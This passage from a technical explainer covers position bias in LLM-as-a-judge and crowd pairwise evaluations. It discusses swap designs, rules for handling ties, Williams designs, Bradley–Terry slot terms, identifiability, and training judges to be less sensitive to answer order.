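Counterbalancing gets the same benefit through the design: the evaluator shows X first in exactly half of the comparisons instead of tossing a coin for each one. In 100 comparisons between equal models, coin tosses give X's win rate a typical error of 5 percentage points, partly because X may come first 55 times rather than 50. Exact balance reduces the error to 3.5 points. The textbook margin of error would still be based on 5, so the analyst has to calculate the variation separately for each slot.

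In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers used a cognitive bias to promote one side. Judges picked that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The manipulation would have looked powerful if the promoted side had always spoken first, and useless if it had always spoken second. Balancing the speaking order let the researchers attribute much of the 67% to speaking first.

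### When some voters always choose the first slot

The calculations so far assume that every voter has the same lean. But Copilot Arena's 86% could also come from a mixture in which 72% of the votes always go to the first slot and the other 28% ignore position. X's average chance of winning would then be

P(X wins) = 0.72 × ½ + 0.28 × σ(Δ).

The loss is much greater in this case:

| Where the 86% comes from | A 62% win rate appears as | Votes needed if slots are ignored | Votes needed if slots are modeled |
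|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter has the same lean (b = 1.8) | 56% | 4.3 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| 72% always choose the first slot, 28% ignore position | 53% | 12.8 times as many | 6.1 times as many |

The last two columns apply to nearly equal models. An analyst who could identify the unbiased 28% of votes and keep only those would need just 3.6 times as many votes in total.

The two cases also differ when one model is far better than the other. If all voters share a moderate lean, the better model can still win nearly every comparison. If 72% of votes ignore the content, even a perfect model can't win more than 64% of comparisons under random order, so a platform that finds a higher win rate can rule out this mix of voters.

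### Swapping and the rules for conflicting verdicts

In a swap design, the judge compares every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If both verdicts favor the same answer, that answer wins. If the verdicts conflict, the evaluator can call the pair a tie, drop it, or combine the judge's probabilities from the two orders.

The choice of rule changes the win rate. This table assumes that b = 1.8 and that chance affects the two verdicts independently:

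| Win rate without position bias | Pairs with conflicting verdicts | Conflicts count as half a win | Conflicts dropped | Log-odds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 62% | 73% | 56% | 73% | 62% |
| 90% | 41% | 79% | 99% | 90% |

Counting a conflict as half a win for each model gives each the average of its win rates in the two slots. Random order gives the same average, so the lead shrinks by the same amount. Averaging the judge's probabilities also produces these figures.

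Dropping pairs whose two verdicts conflict exaggerates the lead instead. X wins both verdicts with probability σ(Δ + b)σ(Δ − b) and loses both with probability σ(−Δ − b)σ(−Δ + b). The ratio is e^(2Δ), so b cancels, but the lead in log-odds doubles from Δ to 2Δ. This would happen even with an unbiased judge, because keeping only matching verdicts favors the stronger side. Halving the log-odds would correct it under this model.

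Averaging the log-odds recovers the original lead, as Swap-Pair's sum does, if b is the same in both orders. It also requires the judge's probabilities, which people and many commercial models don't provide.

Even when order is perfectly balanced, these differences can change which model ranks first. Suppose X is so much better than Y on 15 of 100 prompts that it always wins them, while Y is slightly better on the other 85 and would win 62% of those comparisons without position bias. X would then win 47% overall. With b = 1.8, X wins 52% if conflicts count as half and 56% if they are dropped, because the bias often outweighs Y's small advantage but never X's large one.

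Cai and colleagues point out that averaging over both orders also causes a problem for rankings, because the averaged win rates generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, even if the win rates within each order do. For example, suppose A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and b is 1.8. After averaging, A appears to lead B by 0.52, and B appears to lead C by the same amount. Those leads imply that A leads C by 1.03, but the averaged win rate for A against C implies 1.17, so no single set of scores matches all three results.

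The best rule depends on what the evaluator needs. An evaluator building training data can often drop the conflicting pairs, although this leaves fewer close examples. In best-of-n selection, one response has to win, so a tie only postpones the decision. For a leaderboard, swapping may not be worth the extra calls. With 1,000 calls, an evaluator can judge 500 prompts in both orders or 1,000 prompts once each, with each model first in half of them. Both designs remove the advantage of position, but the second usually gives a more precise overall win rate because it covers more prompts. Swapping is worth the extra calls when individual verdicts matter or when the evaluator wants to measure the flip rate.

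### Ties and probabilities in practice

A small study of chatbots shows how the reported result depends on the rule for combining verdicts from the two orders. In *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qi (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare a new system's replies with those of an older one in 500 conversations. The judge saw each pair in both orders, making 1,000 calls. A system won only if both verdicts favored it, and any other outcome counted as a tie.

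Between 38% and 66% of the results were ties, depending on the quality being judged. On relevance, the new system won 29.8% of comparisons, the older one won 18.2%, and 52% were ties. The new system's win rate could be reported as 30% of all comparisons, 56% with ties counted as half a win, or 62% with ties excluded, so readers need to know how ties were counted. The 52% isn't a flip rate, because the judge could also declare a tie itself.

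Treating every conflict between the two orders as a tie discards information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of answers in both orders and let it choose the first, the second or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, with ties earning half a point, was 56.7% when they turned each output into a verdict and then combined the two verdicts. It was 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities across both orders before picking the most probable outcome. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

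Combining the probabilities first doesn't change accuracy when the two verdicts agree, so the gain came from the pairs where position bias made them conflict. In those pairs, the relative strength of the judge's preferences still carried information about which answer was better.

Picking a winner from the averaged probabilities, however, increased the average squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a firm verdict on an uncertain pair adds a large error when it is wrong. Keeping the averaged probability instead of converting it to a winner reduced the error to 0.222. Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason before answering pushed its probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which leaves less information to average.

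In *Split and Merge*, Li and colleagues tried to remove the first and second positions altogether. They cut both answers into pieces of similar length and alternated the matching pieces in the prompt. If swapping the answers still changed the verdict, the program recut them to make the matching pieces more alike, and the judge compared them again. On average, the method resolved 62% of the pairs that had received inconsistent verdicts.

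Some of that success may have come from the repeated attempts. A judge tossing a coin would agree with itself half the time on each attempt, so two more attempts would "resolve" 75% of its conflicts without improving its judgment. The verdicts also agreed better with those of five people, which coin tossing wouldn't explain. Still, because retrying alone can produce agreement, an evaluator shouldn't retry until the verdicts match and then report consistency as a success.

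### A swap test on 1,200 pairs of summaries

The most detailed test of ties in a swap design is *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a November 2026 study in which four language models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The longer summary initially won 74% of decided comparisons, so the researchers limited each summary to about a tenth of its article's length. The longer one then won 57%.

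The four summarizers can be paired in six ways, so the 200 articles produced 1,200 pairs of summaries. Each of four judges compared every pair in both orders. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below.

They also varied the instructions. In the first version, the judge had to name a winner. In the second, it could answer "Equal". In a more elaborate version, the judge wrote an analysis of each summary separately and then compared the two on informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency, again with an "Equal" option. The table shows how often swapping the summaries changed the result:

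| Judge and place of the article | Winner required: flip rate | "Equal" allowed: flip rate | "Equal" allowed: any change | "Equal" and written analysis: any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, above | 28.0% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, below | 45.9% | 42.1% | 42.8% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, above | 27.1% | 12.8% | 39.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, below | 48.6% | 32.3% | 57.2% | 27.8% |
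| GPT-OSS-120b, above | 25.2% | 14.3% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, below | 23.7% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, above | 53.2% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, below | 32.7% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 13.0% |

"Any change" includes pairs where the judge answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

When the judges had to name a winner, they usually favored the summary next to the article. With the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. With the article at the bottom, it picked the second both times on 26% and the first both times on 7%. A correction based on one layout could therefore make the bias worse in the other. Swapping the summaries works without knowing which position the judge favors.

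Some flips came from random variation rather than the change of order. Repeating identical prompts on 50 articles, with the summaries above the article, changed only 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so order must explain nearly all of its flips. The same test changed 14.9% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts, so random variation alone could account for more than half of its 23.7% flip rate in that layout.

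Letting the judge answer "Equal" reduced the flip rate in seven of the eight settings, but in six it increased the total number of verdicts that changed with the order. Many reversals became cases where the judge picked a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article on top, the flip rate fell by more than half, but these cases made up another 26% of pairs.

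DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the tie option, yet its flip rate with the article on top rose from 53% to 70%. The change in instructions alone strengthened its preference for the first summary. Evaluators who add a tie option therefore need to repeat the swap test, even if the judge almost never declares a tie.

Combining "Equal" with the written analyses worked better. It reduced the changes by 44% to 65% in every setting, compared with judging the same four criteria without either. The improvement was smaller compared with a plain request for a winner, because separating the criteria had often increased the changes. The combined method did better than the plain request in seven settings but worse for GPT-4o-mini with the article on top. The questions also differed, since the plain request was for an overall preference and the combined method required four separate judgments.

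Much of the consistency came from ties. The combined method picked the same winner in both orders in 9% to 29% of the judgments and answered "Equal" both times in 51% to 67%. The simplest version picked a consistent winner on 47% to 76% of pairs. No people judged the summaries, so we can't tell whether the judges had stopped reporting differences that didn't exist or had stopped detecting small real ones.

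Changes were also much more common for informativeness than for fluency, with median rates of 43% and 4% under the combined method. Both summaries usually read well, so "Equal" was an easy answer for fluency. Judging informativeness required choosing between different facts, and many of those choices still depended on order.

Dropping every conflict would have left few complete rankings. Ranking three summaries of the same article requires three consistent verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave all three for only 117 of 800 triples (15%) when it had to name winners with the article at the top. None of those 117 contained a cycle, so the remaining verdicts were coherent.

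### Orders for more than two candidates

Even four candidates can appear in 24 different orders, so evaluators usually show a few orders and average the results. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process audio, describes reducing position bias by averaging over either rotations or all possible orders, which requires more computing.

Random permutations are the easiest choice. Sometimes they require no extra runs, because the judge already runs several times. For example, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, which describes a puzzle-solving system, suggests shuffling the candidates between the judge's three runs. But a few random orders can be quite unbalanced. With four random orders of four candidates, a given candidate has a 32% chance of never appearing first, and the chance that each candidate appears first exactly once is only 9%.

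A Latin square puts every candidate in every slot equally often. It is a grid in which each row is an order, each column is a slot, and every candidate appears once in each row and once in each column. In the simplest Latin square, each row is a rotation of the previous one, with the first candidate moved to the end.

Rotations balance the slots but keep neighbors together. A Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances which candidate comes immediately before which:

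| Method | Orders of A, B, C and D | Appearances per slot | Candidate immediately before B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | One each | A three times |
| Williams design | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB | One each | A, C and D once each |
| All permutations | All 24 orders | Six each | A, C and D six times each |

To see why neighbors matter, suppose A is so good that the judge scores whatever comes right after it 0.4 points too low. With rotations, B follows A in three of the four orders, so B loses an average of 0.3 points while C and D lose nothing. In the Williams design, B, C and D each follow A once, so each loses an average of 0.1 points. The judge's mistake no longer changes how B, C and D rank against each other, and the Williams design needs no more calls than rotations do.

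In this Williams design, each candidate in a pair also comes before the other in two of the four orders, whether or not they are adjacent. With rotations, A comes before B three times but before D only once. This imbalance could matter for language models that process text from beginning to end, because their processing of each answer can draw on everything before it.

An even number of candidates needs only as many orders as there are candidates. For an odd number, the usual Williams construction needs twice as many, so five candidates take ten orders. The construction balances only immediate neighbors and doesn't show each pair in every part of the list, so an effect that appears only when B follows A at the end would remain unbalanced.

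Williams designs seem most useful when people judge a short series, because each case can influence the next. For example, twenty reviewers judging four cases could split into four groups of five, with each group following one of the design's four orders. For language models, exact balance may matter less than using several different orders.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested for position bias in the list of scores in a judge's instructions, rather than in lists of answers. Six open models scored texts from 1 to 5. Some favored the score listed first and others the score listed last. When the team rotated the list on a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first score listed 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without position bias.

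The team then averaged ten scores per text using three sets of orders. The balanced set used five rotations and their five reversals, the second used ten random orders, and the third repeated the normal order ten times. Balanced and random orders agreed with human ratings about equally well, with a detectable difference in only two of 12 tests. Balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than the repeated normal order did in eight tests, mainly for judges with a strong bias.

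Repeating the normal order ten times produced only 8% of the improvement that came from ten balanced orders. Three different orders produced 70% of it, and five produced 87%. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the order rather than from asking again. In the rotations and reversals, each score could directly follow only two others. Random orders varied the preceding score more but did no better, so its effect was probably small in this task.

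When a judge rated several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifted the average score for one of them by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. An evaluator who shuffles the answers but always lists accuracy before tone could miss this effect.

Averaging several orders doesn't guarantee better selections. In the text-to-SQL experiment, permutations made the choice of query more consistent but barely changed its accuracy.

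### Does telling a judge to ignore order work?

Telling the judge to ignore order takes one sentence and, unlike swapping, no extra calls, but the best available test suggests that it has almost no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the instruction alongside swapping and counting conflicts as ties.

In the experiment with score lists, Xu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the order of the options. They measured position bias as the spread of the bonuses the judges gave to different places in the list, with zero meaning no bias. The average was 0.377 with the normal instructions and 0.373 with the added one, a reduction of 1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias by 8%. Giving the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%, but a clear bias remained.

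This test shows that a judge can keep a position bias even when explicitly told to ignore it. The test used lists of scores, so the result may not hold for pairs of answers. A team could easily check pairs by running the same swap test with and without the instruction.

Instructions can reduce other biases, such as a preference for answers with citations. In one set of comparisons in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.5 picked the slightly weaker answer 50.5% of the time when that answer displayed sources. Strict instructions to ignore citations and to call a tie when the substance was equal reduced that rate to 0%.

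However, the strict instructions also made the judges overlook differences in quality between correct answers. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one without citations usually explained it more completely. Two people independently preferred that answer in 91 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges called many of these pairs ties. They could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

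The judges often gave citations as a reason for their choice, which may explain why an instruction could change their behavior. A judge is less likely to write that it chose an answer because it came first. If position influences the verdict without appearing in the judge's stated reasons, a rule about acceptable reasons can do little to prevent it.

Removing the citations worked better than telling the judges to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer as a standard record of its content, without the citation formatting, before the judge compared the records. This recovered at least 96.5% of the preferences for the better answer but required a second model call. Swapping likewise changes what the judge sees instead of relying on the judge to ignore the order.

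### Errors that balanced order can't fix

A judge can be wrong in both orders. Suppose it prefers confident, elaborate answers, and the elaborate answer in a pair contains a mistake. The judge may pick that answer whether it comes first or second. A swap test then records a consistent winner, and repeating the test does not reveal the error.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, made answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them. When two answers contained the same facts, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a plain Bradley–Terry fit found, on average, only half of the five best answers in a pool of 30. More comparisons didn't help, because the fit was converging on the wrong ranking.

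Changing the order can reveal the effect of position because the same answer appears in different positions. But an elaborate answer is elaborate in either position, so changing the order can't show whether the judge favors elaboration for its own sake. If elaborate answers receive a bonus of 1, the verdicts look the same whether those answers are better by 1 or the judge overrates them by 1. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as trusted labels, or versions of the same content with and without the elaboration.

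Position bias can also depend on the content of the answer in each slot. Zhao and colleagues included pairs of identical answers without citations to separate general position bias from bias that depends on citations. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge gives the cited answer a bonus of 1 in log-odds only when it comes first. The cited answer then wins 73% of the time in the first slot and 50% in the second. Its average win rate across the two orders is 62%, so swapping turns part of a position effect into an apparent difference in quality. Averaging the log-odds instead still leaves the cited answer with a lead of 0.5.

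An evaluator can check whether position bias varies with the type of answer or the model by calculating the first slot's share of votes separately for cited and uncited answers, long and short ones, or different models. Both this check and recovering the precision lost to the bias require a record of which slot each answer appeared in. If one model always came first and nobody recorded it, the problem can't be detected from the votes. Reshuffling the saved answers doesn't fix this, so the evaluator has to collect new judgments.

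## Can position bias be estimated or trained away?

Analysts can estimate position bias and remove it from a ranking if they know where each answer appeared and can separate the advantage of a position from the strengths of the models using the comparisons they have. Training can make a judge less sensitive to order, but it hasn't eliminated the problem, and some of the added consistency comes from the judge choosing the same wrong answer in both orders. Scoring each answer separately removes the positions, but it produces ties and doesn't clearly improve accuracy.

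### A formula from 1977

The slot term b goes back to Davidson and Beaver (1977), who extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover order effects such as home advantage in sport. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes their formula for chess, where white moves first:

logit P(i beats j) = θ_i − θ_j + (α/2)x, where x is 1 if i plays white and −1 if i plays black.

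Here θ is a player's strength, and α/2 corresponds to b. Glickman fitted an extended version to 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019. For two equal players of average strength, the fitted model predicts that white wins 54.5% of the games that don't end in a draw. That makes b about 0.18, or 32 Elo points, which is a tenth of the top slot's advantage in Copilot Arena.

The fit estimates white's advantage and the players' strengths together, so playing white more often doesn't raise a player's estimated strength. The same is true for a chatbot whose answers came first more often, if the formula describes the judge correctly.

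### A slot term for each judge

Cai and colleagues built DIAL to combine many LLM verdicts with a small number of human ones. It starts by giving each judge k its own score for every model and its own slot term:

logit P(judge k prefers i to j) = s_ki − s_kj ± b_k, with a plus if i comes first and a minus if it comes second.

After fitting this formula, the analyst discards b_k and keeps the scores. A Bradley–Terry model fitted instead to win rates averaged over both orders is generally misspecified, because averaging shrinks small leads more than large ones. With b = 1.8, a lead of 0.1 shrinks by half and a lead of 5 by 22%. A's lead over C then no longer equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, as the model requires. Cai and colleagues note that the practical error may be small when all the leads are modest, because averaging then shrinks them by about the same factor.

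The next step splits the judges' scores into a consensus and the directions in which the judges disagree. Human votes then calibrate the result. In the simplest version, the human scores are a multiple of the LLM consensus, so with 20 chatbots the votes only have to determine one number instead of 19. This version fails if people rank the chatbots differently from the judges. Cai and colleagues therefore choose how much weight to give the LLM verdicts by estimating how well each weighting would predict a human vote left out of the fit.

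The team collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, with every pair shown in both orders. To test the slot term, they used five order-sensitive judges in three conditions: a balanced display, a one-sided display with only 5% of the pairs swapped, and the same one-sided display plus eight artificial judges that choose by position alone. They scored each method on how well it predicted held-out human votes.

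A fit that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order got much worse under the one-sided display. The artificial judges made it even worse, and also worsened a version of DIAL without slot terms. The full version of DIAL stayed stable in all three situations.

The artificial judges were an easy case for DIAL because a judge that follows only position fits DIAL's formula perfectly, with equal scores for all models and a large b. Real judges may fit it less well. DIAL also has no term for position in the human votes, so if people favored one side and some models appeared there more often, that advantage would carry over into the calibrated ranking.

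### Is a judge biased or just bad?

Some ranking methods also estimate how well each judge tells good answers from bad ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the quality gap between two models by a sensitivity γ for each judge. A judge with a low γ barely responds to quality, so an evaluator might drop it. But if the formula leaves out position, a position-biased judge looks less sensitive to quality than it is, for the same reason that random order shrinks a model's lead.

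Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, added terms to this formula for position, length, and a judge's preference for its own model family. They reanalyzed 65,208 judgments from four datasets. Including position raised the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout on one dataset from 0.36 to 0.67. On three of the four datasets, it also changed which judges someone would drop if they removed the three least sensitive.

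The slot term also reduced the error in predicting the judges' held-out verdicts by 14% to 23%. But knowing the order helps to predict verdicts that depend on it, so human votes are a better test of whether the scores improved. On MT-Bench, the log loss (a measure of prediction error) for human votes fell from 0.569 to 0.560, or by about 1.5%. The correction also moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1 into first place, which matched the human ranking. The other four models were already in the right order.

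Adding a slot term can't recover information that a judge's verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99% of the time when it was given the same pairs in both orders, and it ranked 17th of 18 judges in sensitivity estimated without a slot term. In a test that included its slot term, its estimated sensitivity was zero, so its low rank doesn't seem to have been caused by leaving the term out.

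### When can the data reveal the slot's advantage?

Suppose a benchmark always shows baseline B first, and the challengers X, Y and Z never meet each other. The win rate against X depends only on s_B − s_X + b, where s_B and s_X are the models' scores and b is the effect of being shown first. If we lower s_B by 1 and raise b by 1, every predicted win rate stays the same, so s_B and b can't be determined separately from the data. Statisticians call such values unidentifiable. Adding more votes or challengers doesn't help. We can still rank the challengers against each other, but we can't tell whether any of them is better than the baseline.

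Three models that meet in a cycle are enough to solve this, even if each pair appears in only one order:

| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 73% | 1.0 |
| B | C | 62% | 0.5 |
| C | A | 50% | 0.0 |

The quality gaps A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. Their sum is 1.5, which makes b 0.5. Subtracting b from each log-odds shows that A leads both B and C by 0.5 and that B and C are equally good.

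Cai and colleagues prove that when comparisons link all the models, directly or through others, the data identify b if some loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. Each step in a loop counts as +1 if it goes from the model shown first to the one shown second, and as −1 if it goes the other way. A pair shown in both orders forms a two-step loop with a total of 2. Any triangle of comparisons is also enough, because three steps of plus or minus 1 can't add up to zero.

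A loop of four comparisons can fail to reveal position bias. If a benchmark adds a second baseline, always shows both baselines first, and never compares them with each other, the bias alternates in sign around every loop and cancels out. Comparing the two baselines would fix this.

By this rule, the slot term could correct the ranking from the program that always shows the alphabetically earlier model first, because that program's comparisons contain triangles. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated a similar case in which each pair met once and the lower-numbered competitor always had the advantage. The plain Bradley–Terry fit's error grew with the advantage, and adding more competitors didn't reduce it. With a term for the advantage, the error stayed much smaller.

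However, a fit that relies on triangles will treat a cycle in a judge's preferences as position bias even when the cycle arises because the judge's criteria change from pair to pair. Showing some pairs in both orders avoids this, because it compares each of those pairs with itself.

Even when the data identify b, the estimate of it can be imprecise. If a closely matched challenger and baseline are compared 1,000 times, with the challenger first in only 5% of the comparisons, the estimate of the challenger's lead is about as precise as one from 190 balanced comparisons. An evaluation with many challengers loses less precision if they all share the same b, because every comparison that puts a challenger first helps to estimate it.

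### Why length is harder to correct than position

Comparisons alone can't show whether elaborate answers are better or the judge merely overrates them. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, using a formula with a term for each answer's position and a bonus, c, for elaborate answers.

Changing c and refitting the quality scores left the fit to the data exactly as good as before, and c was no easier to estimate from sets with 26 times as many comparisons. The slot term doesn't have this problem, because the same answers appeared in both slots.

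Software may still report a value for c, because many fitting methods assume that all the values are fairly small. Here, that means assuming that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones on average. The correction worked well where this was true, raising the share of the five best answers that the ranking found from 50% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. But it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43% on a set of news summaries where people scored longer ones higher.

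Xu and colleagues propose collecting some trusted verdicts and applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the plain ranking does. With five trusted verdicts, this test wrongly approved the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, but the trials used only 60 sets of answers, so the share of sets at risk of a wrong approval could still be as high as 6%. The test was also conservative, approving the correction in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was misleading the judge, even with 40 trusted verdicts.

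They also propose a design that makes c identifiable. The evaluator writes each answer in a plain and an elaborate version and gives both versions the same quality score. Comparing the two versions reveals the bonus directly, much as showing a pair in both orders reveals the slot's advantage.

Correcting for position alone did little for these judges, which found 61% of the best answers with or without a majority vote over both orders. A judge with a strong position bias can still rank answers well if it sees them in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 had an estimated slot term of 1.36, enough for it to pick the first of two equal answers 80% of the time, but it found all five of the best answers in the one set it judged.

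### When one constant isn't enough

DIAL gives each judge a single position-bias term for all its comparisons in a benchmark. But a judge's position bias can vary between tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's was modest on chatbot questions and extreme on software tasks.

Suppose a judge with no position bias on chat answers but a b of 2 on summaries compares two equally good models, X and Y. X comes first in every summary comparison and second in every chat comparison. If there are equal numbers of each, both models come first half the time. X wins 88% of the summary comparisons and 50% of the chat comparisons. A fit with a single slot term would put b at 1 and give X a false lead of 1, or 174 Elo points. A separate slot term for each task wouldn't help, because the order never changes within a task, so the evaluator has to vary it there.

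Bias might also depend on how good the answers are. In Glickman's chess model, the advantage of playing white changes with the two players' average strength:

α = α₀ + α₁(θ_i + θ_j)/2.

The estimated change is small. Between equal players, white wins 54.5% of decisive games at average strength and 55.4% among much stronger players, and the 95% interval for α₁ runs from 0.000 to 0.074. The model with a varying advantage ranks best in Glickman's comparison, but the model with a constant advantage ranks below the one with no advantage, which is odd given the clear evidence that white has an advantage. The chess data are therefore weak evidence that order effects depend on strength. The formula could still help test whether a judge relies more on position when both answers are excellent than when both are poor.

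Two excellent answers can be as close in quality as two terrible ones, so a pair's average strength doesn't determine its closeness. Verdicts flip more often on close pairs, but this would happen even if the position bias b were constant, so it doesn't show that the bias is stronger there. To check whether b is constant, an analyst can take half the difference between the log-odds of a given answer winning in the two orders and see whether it stays the same as the quality gap changes.

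The position effect would vary with the quality gap between completions if Copilot Arena's 86% vote share for the top completion came from a mixture in which 72% of votes always go to the top completion and the rest ignore position. Measured as half the difference in log-odds between the two orders, the effect would be 1.8 for equally good completions and 2.7 if one completion led by 3 in log-odds among the unbiased voters. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would then put that lead at about 1.6 instead of 3, so a formula that corrects for position with one constant would seriously underestimate the better model's lead.

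### Training a judge on both orders

Developers can also try to change the judge itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to reason about two answers and pick the better one. They made 22,000 training pairs in which they knew, or could reasonably assume, which answer was better. Some pairs, for example, contained a right and a wrong answer to the same math problem.

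One version of the training showed each pair in a single random order and rewarded correct verdicts. Another did the same with both orders. A third rewarded the judge only when it was correct in both orders. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be consistent across orders.

The table shows the results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with known right answers. The two middle columns follow from the published accuracy figures:

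| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| J1 8B, one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| J1 8B, both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| J1 8B, reward only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| J1 70B, both orders | 61.2% | 22.8% | 16.0% | 72.6% |

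Training on both orders gave almost the same results here as training on one random order. The stricter reward made the judge much more consistent but slightly less accurate on average. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 percentage points, while the share it judged correctly in neither order rose by 5.8 points.

The larger model was more accurate and less sensitive to order, although its verdict still flipped on 22% of the pairs.

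The stricter reward looked somewhat better on JudgeBench, where it raised the share of pairs that the 8B judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%. But it may have reversed the judge's slot preference. The judge was right 63% of the time in one order and 51% in the other after ordinary training on both orders, compared with 52% and 65% after training with the stricter reward. The Writing-Zero judge's slot preference also reversed during training, although reinforcement learning eventually brought it close to an even split.

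In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. It first learned to apply written criteria. It then learned from pairs of good and bad judgments to disregard changes in order, length and formatting. In the last stage, it earned a reward when its separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them. This can discourage position bias indirectly, because position can't affect the score of an answer judged separately. If the judge scores one answer 8 and the other 6 but picks the lower-scored one because of its position, it doesn't earn the reward.

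After training, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a standard test set, up from 69.6%. Without the second stage, agreement was 75.7%, about one point lower. On the team's own benchmark, the second stage added 3.4 points. Because that stage covered length and formatting as well as order, we can't tell how much of either gain came from reducing position bias.

### Making order irrelevant

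A model's design can also prevent order from mattering. In most chatbots, the second answer's tokens can attend to the first answer, but the first answer's tokens can't attend to the second. A designer could stop the two answers from attending to each other, number their tokens from the same starting point, and combine the results with a rule that treats both alike. Swapping the answers would then never change the winner. In the recommendation study, reordering the list hardly affected the order-blind reranker.

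The drawback is that the model can't process one answer in light of the other, so it might miss a small difference that a direct comparison would reveal. Processing both answers equally in light of each other would keep the symmetry, but a model trained to read in one direction would probably need retraining.

Scoring each answer in a separate prompt also makes order irrelevant and doesn't require a new design. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 to do this on the same pairs. The model gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 and received a reward when the better answer got the higher score.

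On PPE Correctness, the 8B version scored the right answer higher on 53.8% of pairs, gave both answers the same score on 9.4%, and got 36.8% wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that separate scoring beats pairwise judging, because the pairwise judges were right in both orders on at most 43.9% of pairs. But that measure gives a pairwise judge no credit for being right in only one order. If a tie counts as half right, separate scoring is 58.5% accurate, almost the same as the pairwise judges' 58.0% to 58.8%. For the 70B models, separate scoring was 71.9% accurate and pairwise judging was 72.6% accurate. Separate scoring barely changed overall accuracy, but it replaced the flips with ties and consistent mistakes.

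Ties are more common without this training. The original 8B Llama model gave both answers the same score on 25% of the pairs. Averaging the scores from several runs reduced ties but requires more computing.

A judge's scores may also be poorly calibrated, so that a one-point difference means more in one part of the scale than in another. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. The scores bunched around a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Even models from the same family often disagreed about the same texts, so an 8 from one judge may not mean the same as an 8 from another.

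The evaluator can reduce the bunching of scores by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of recording only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives one text a 30% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, and gives another text 10%, 60% and 30% for the same scores. Both would normally receive an 8, but their weighted averages are 7.8 and 8.2.

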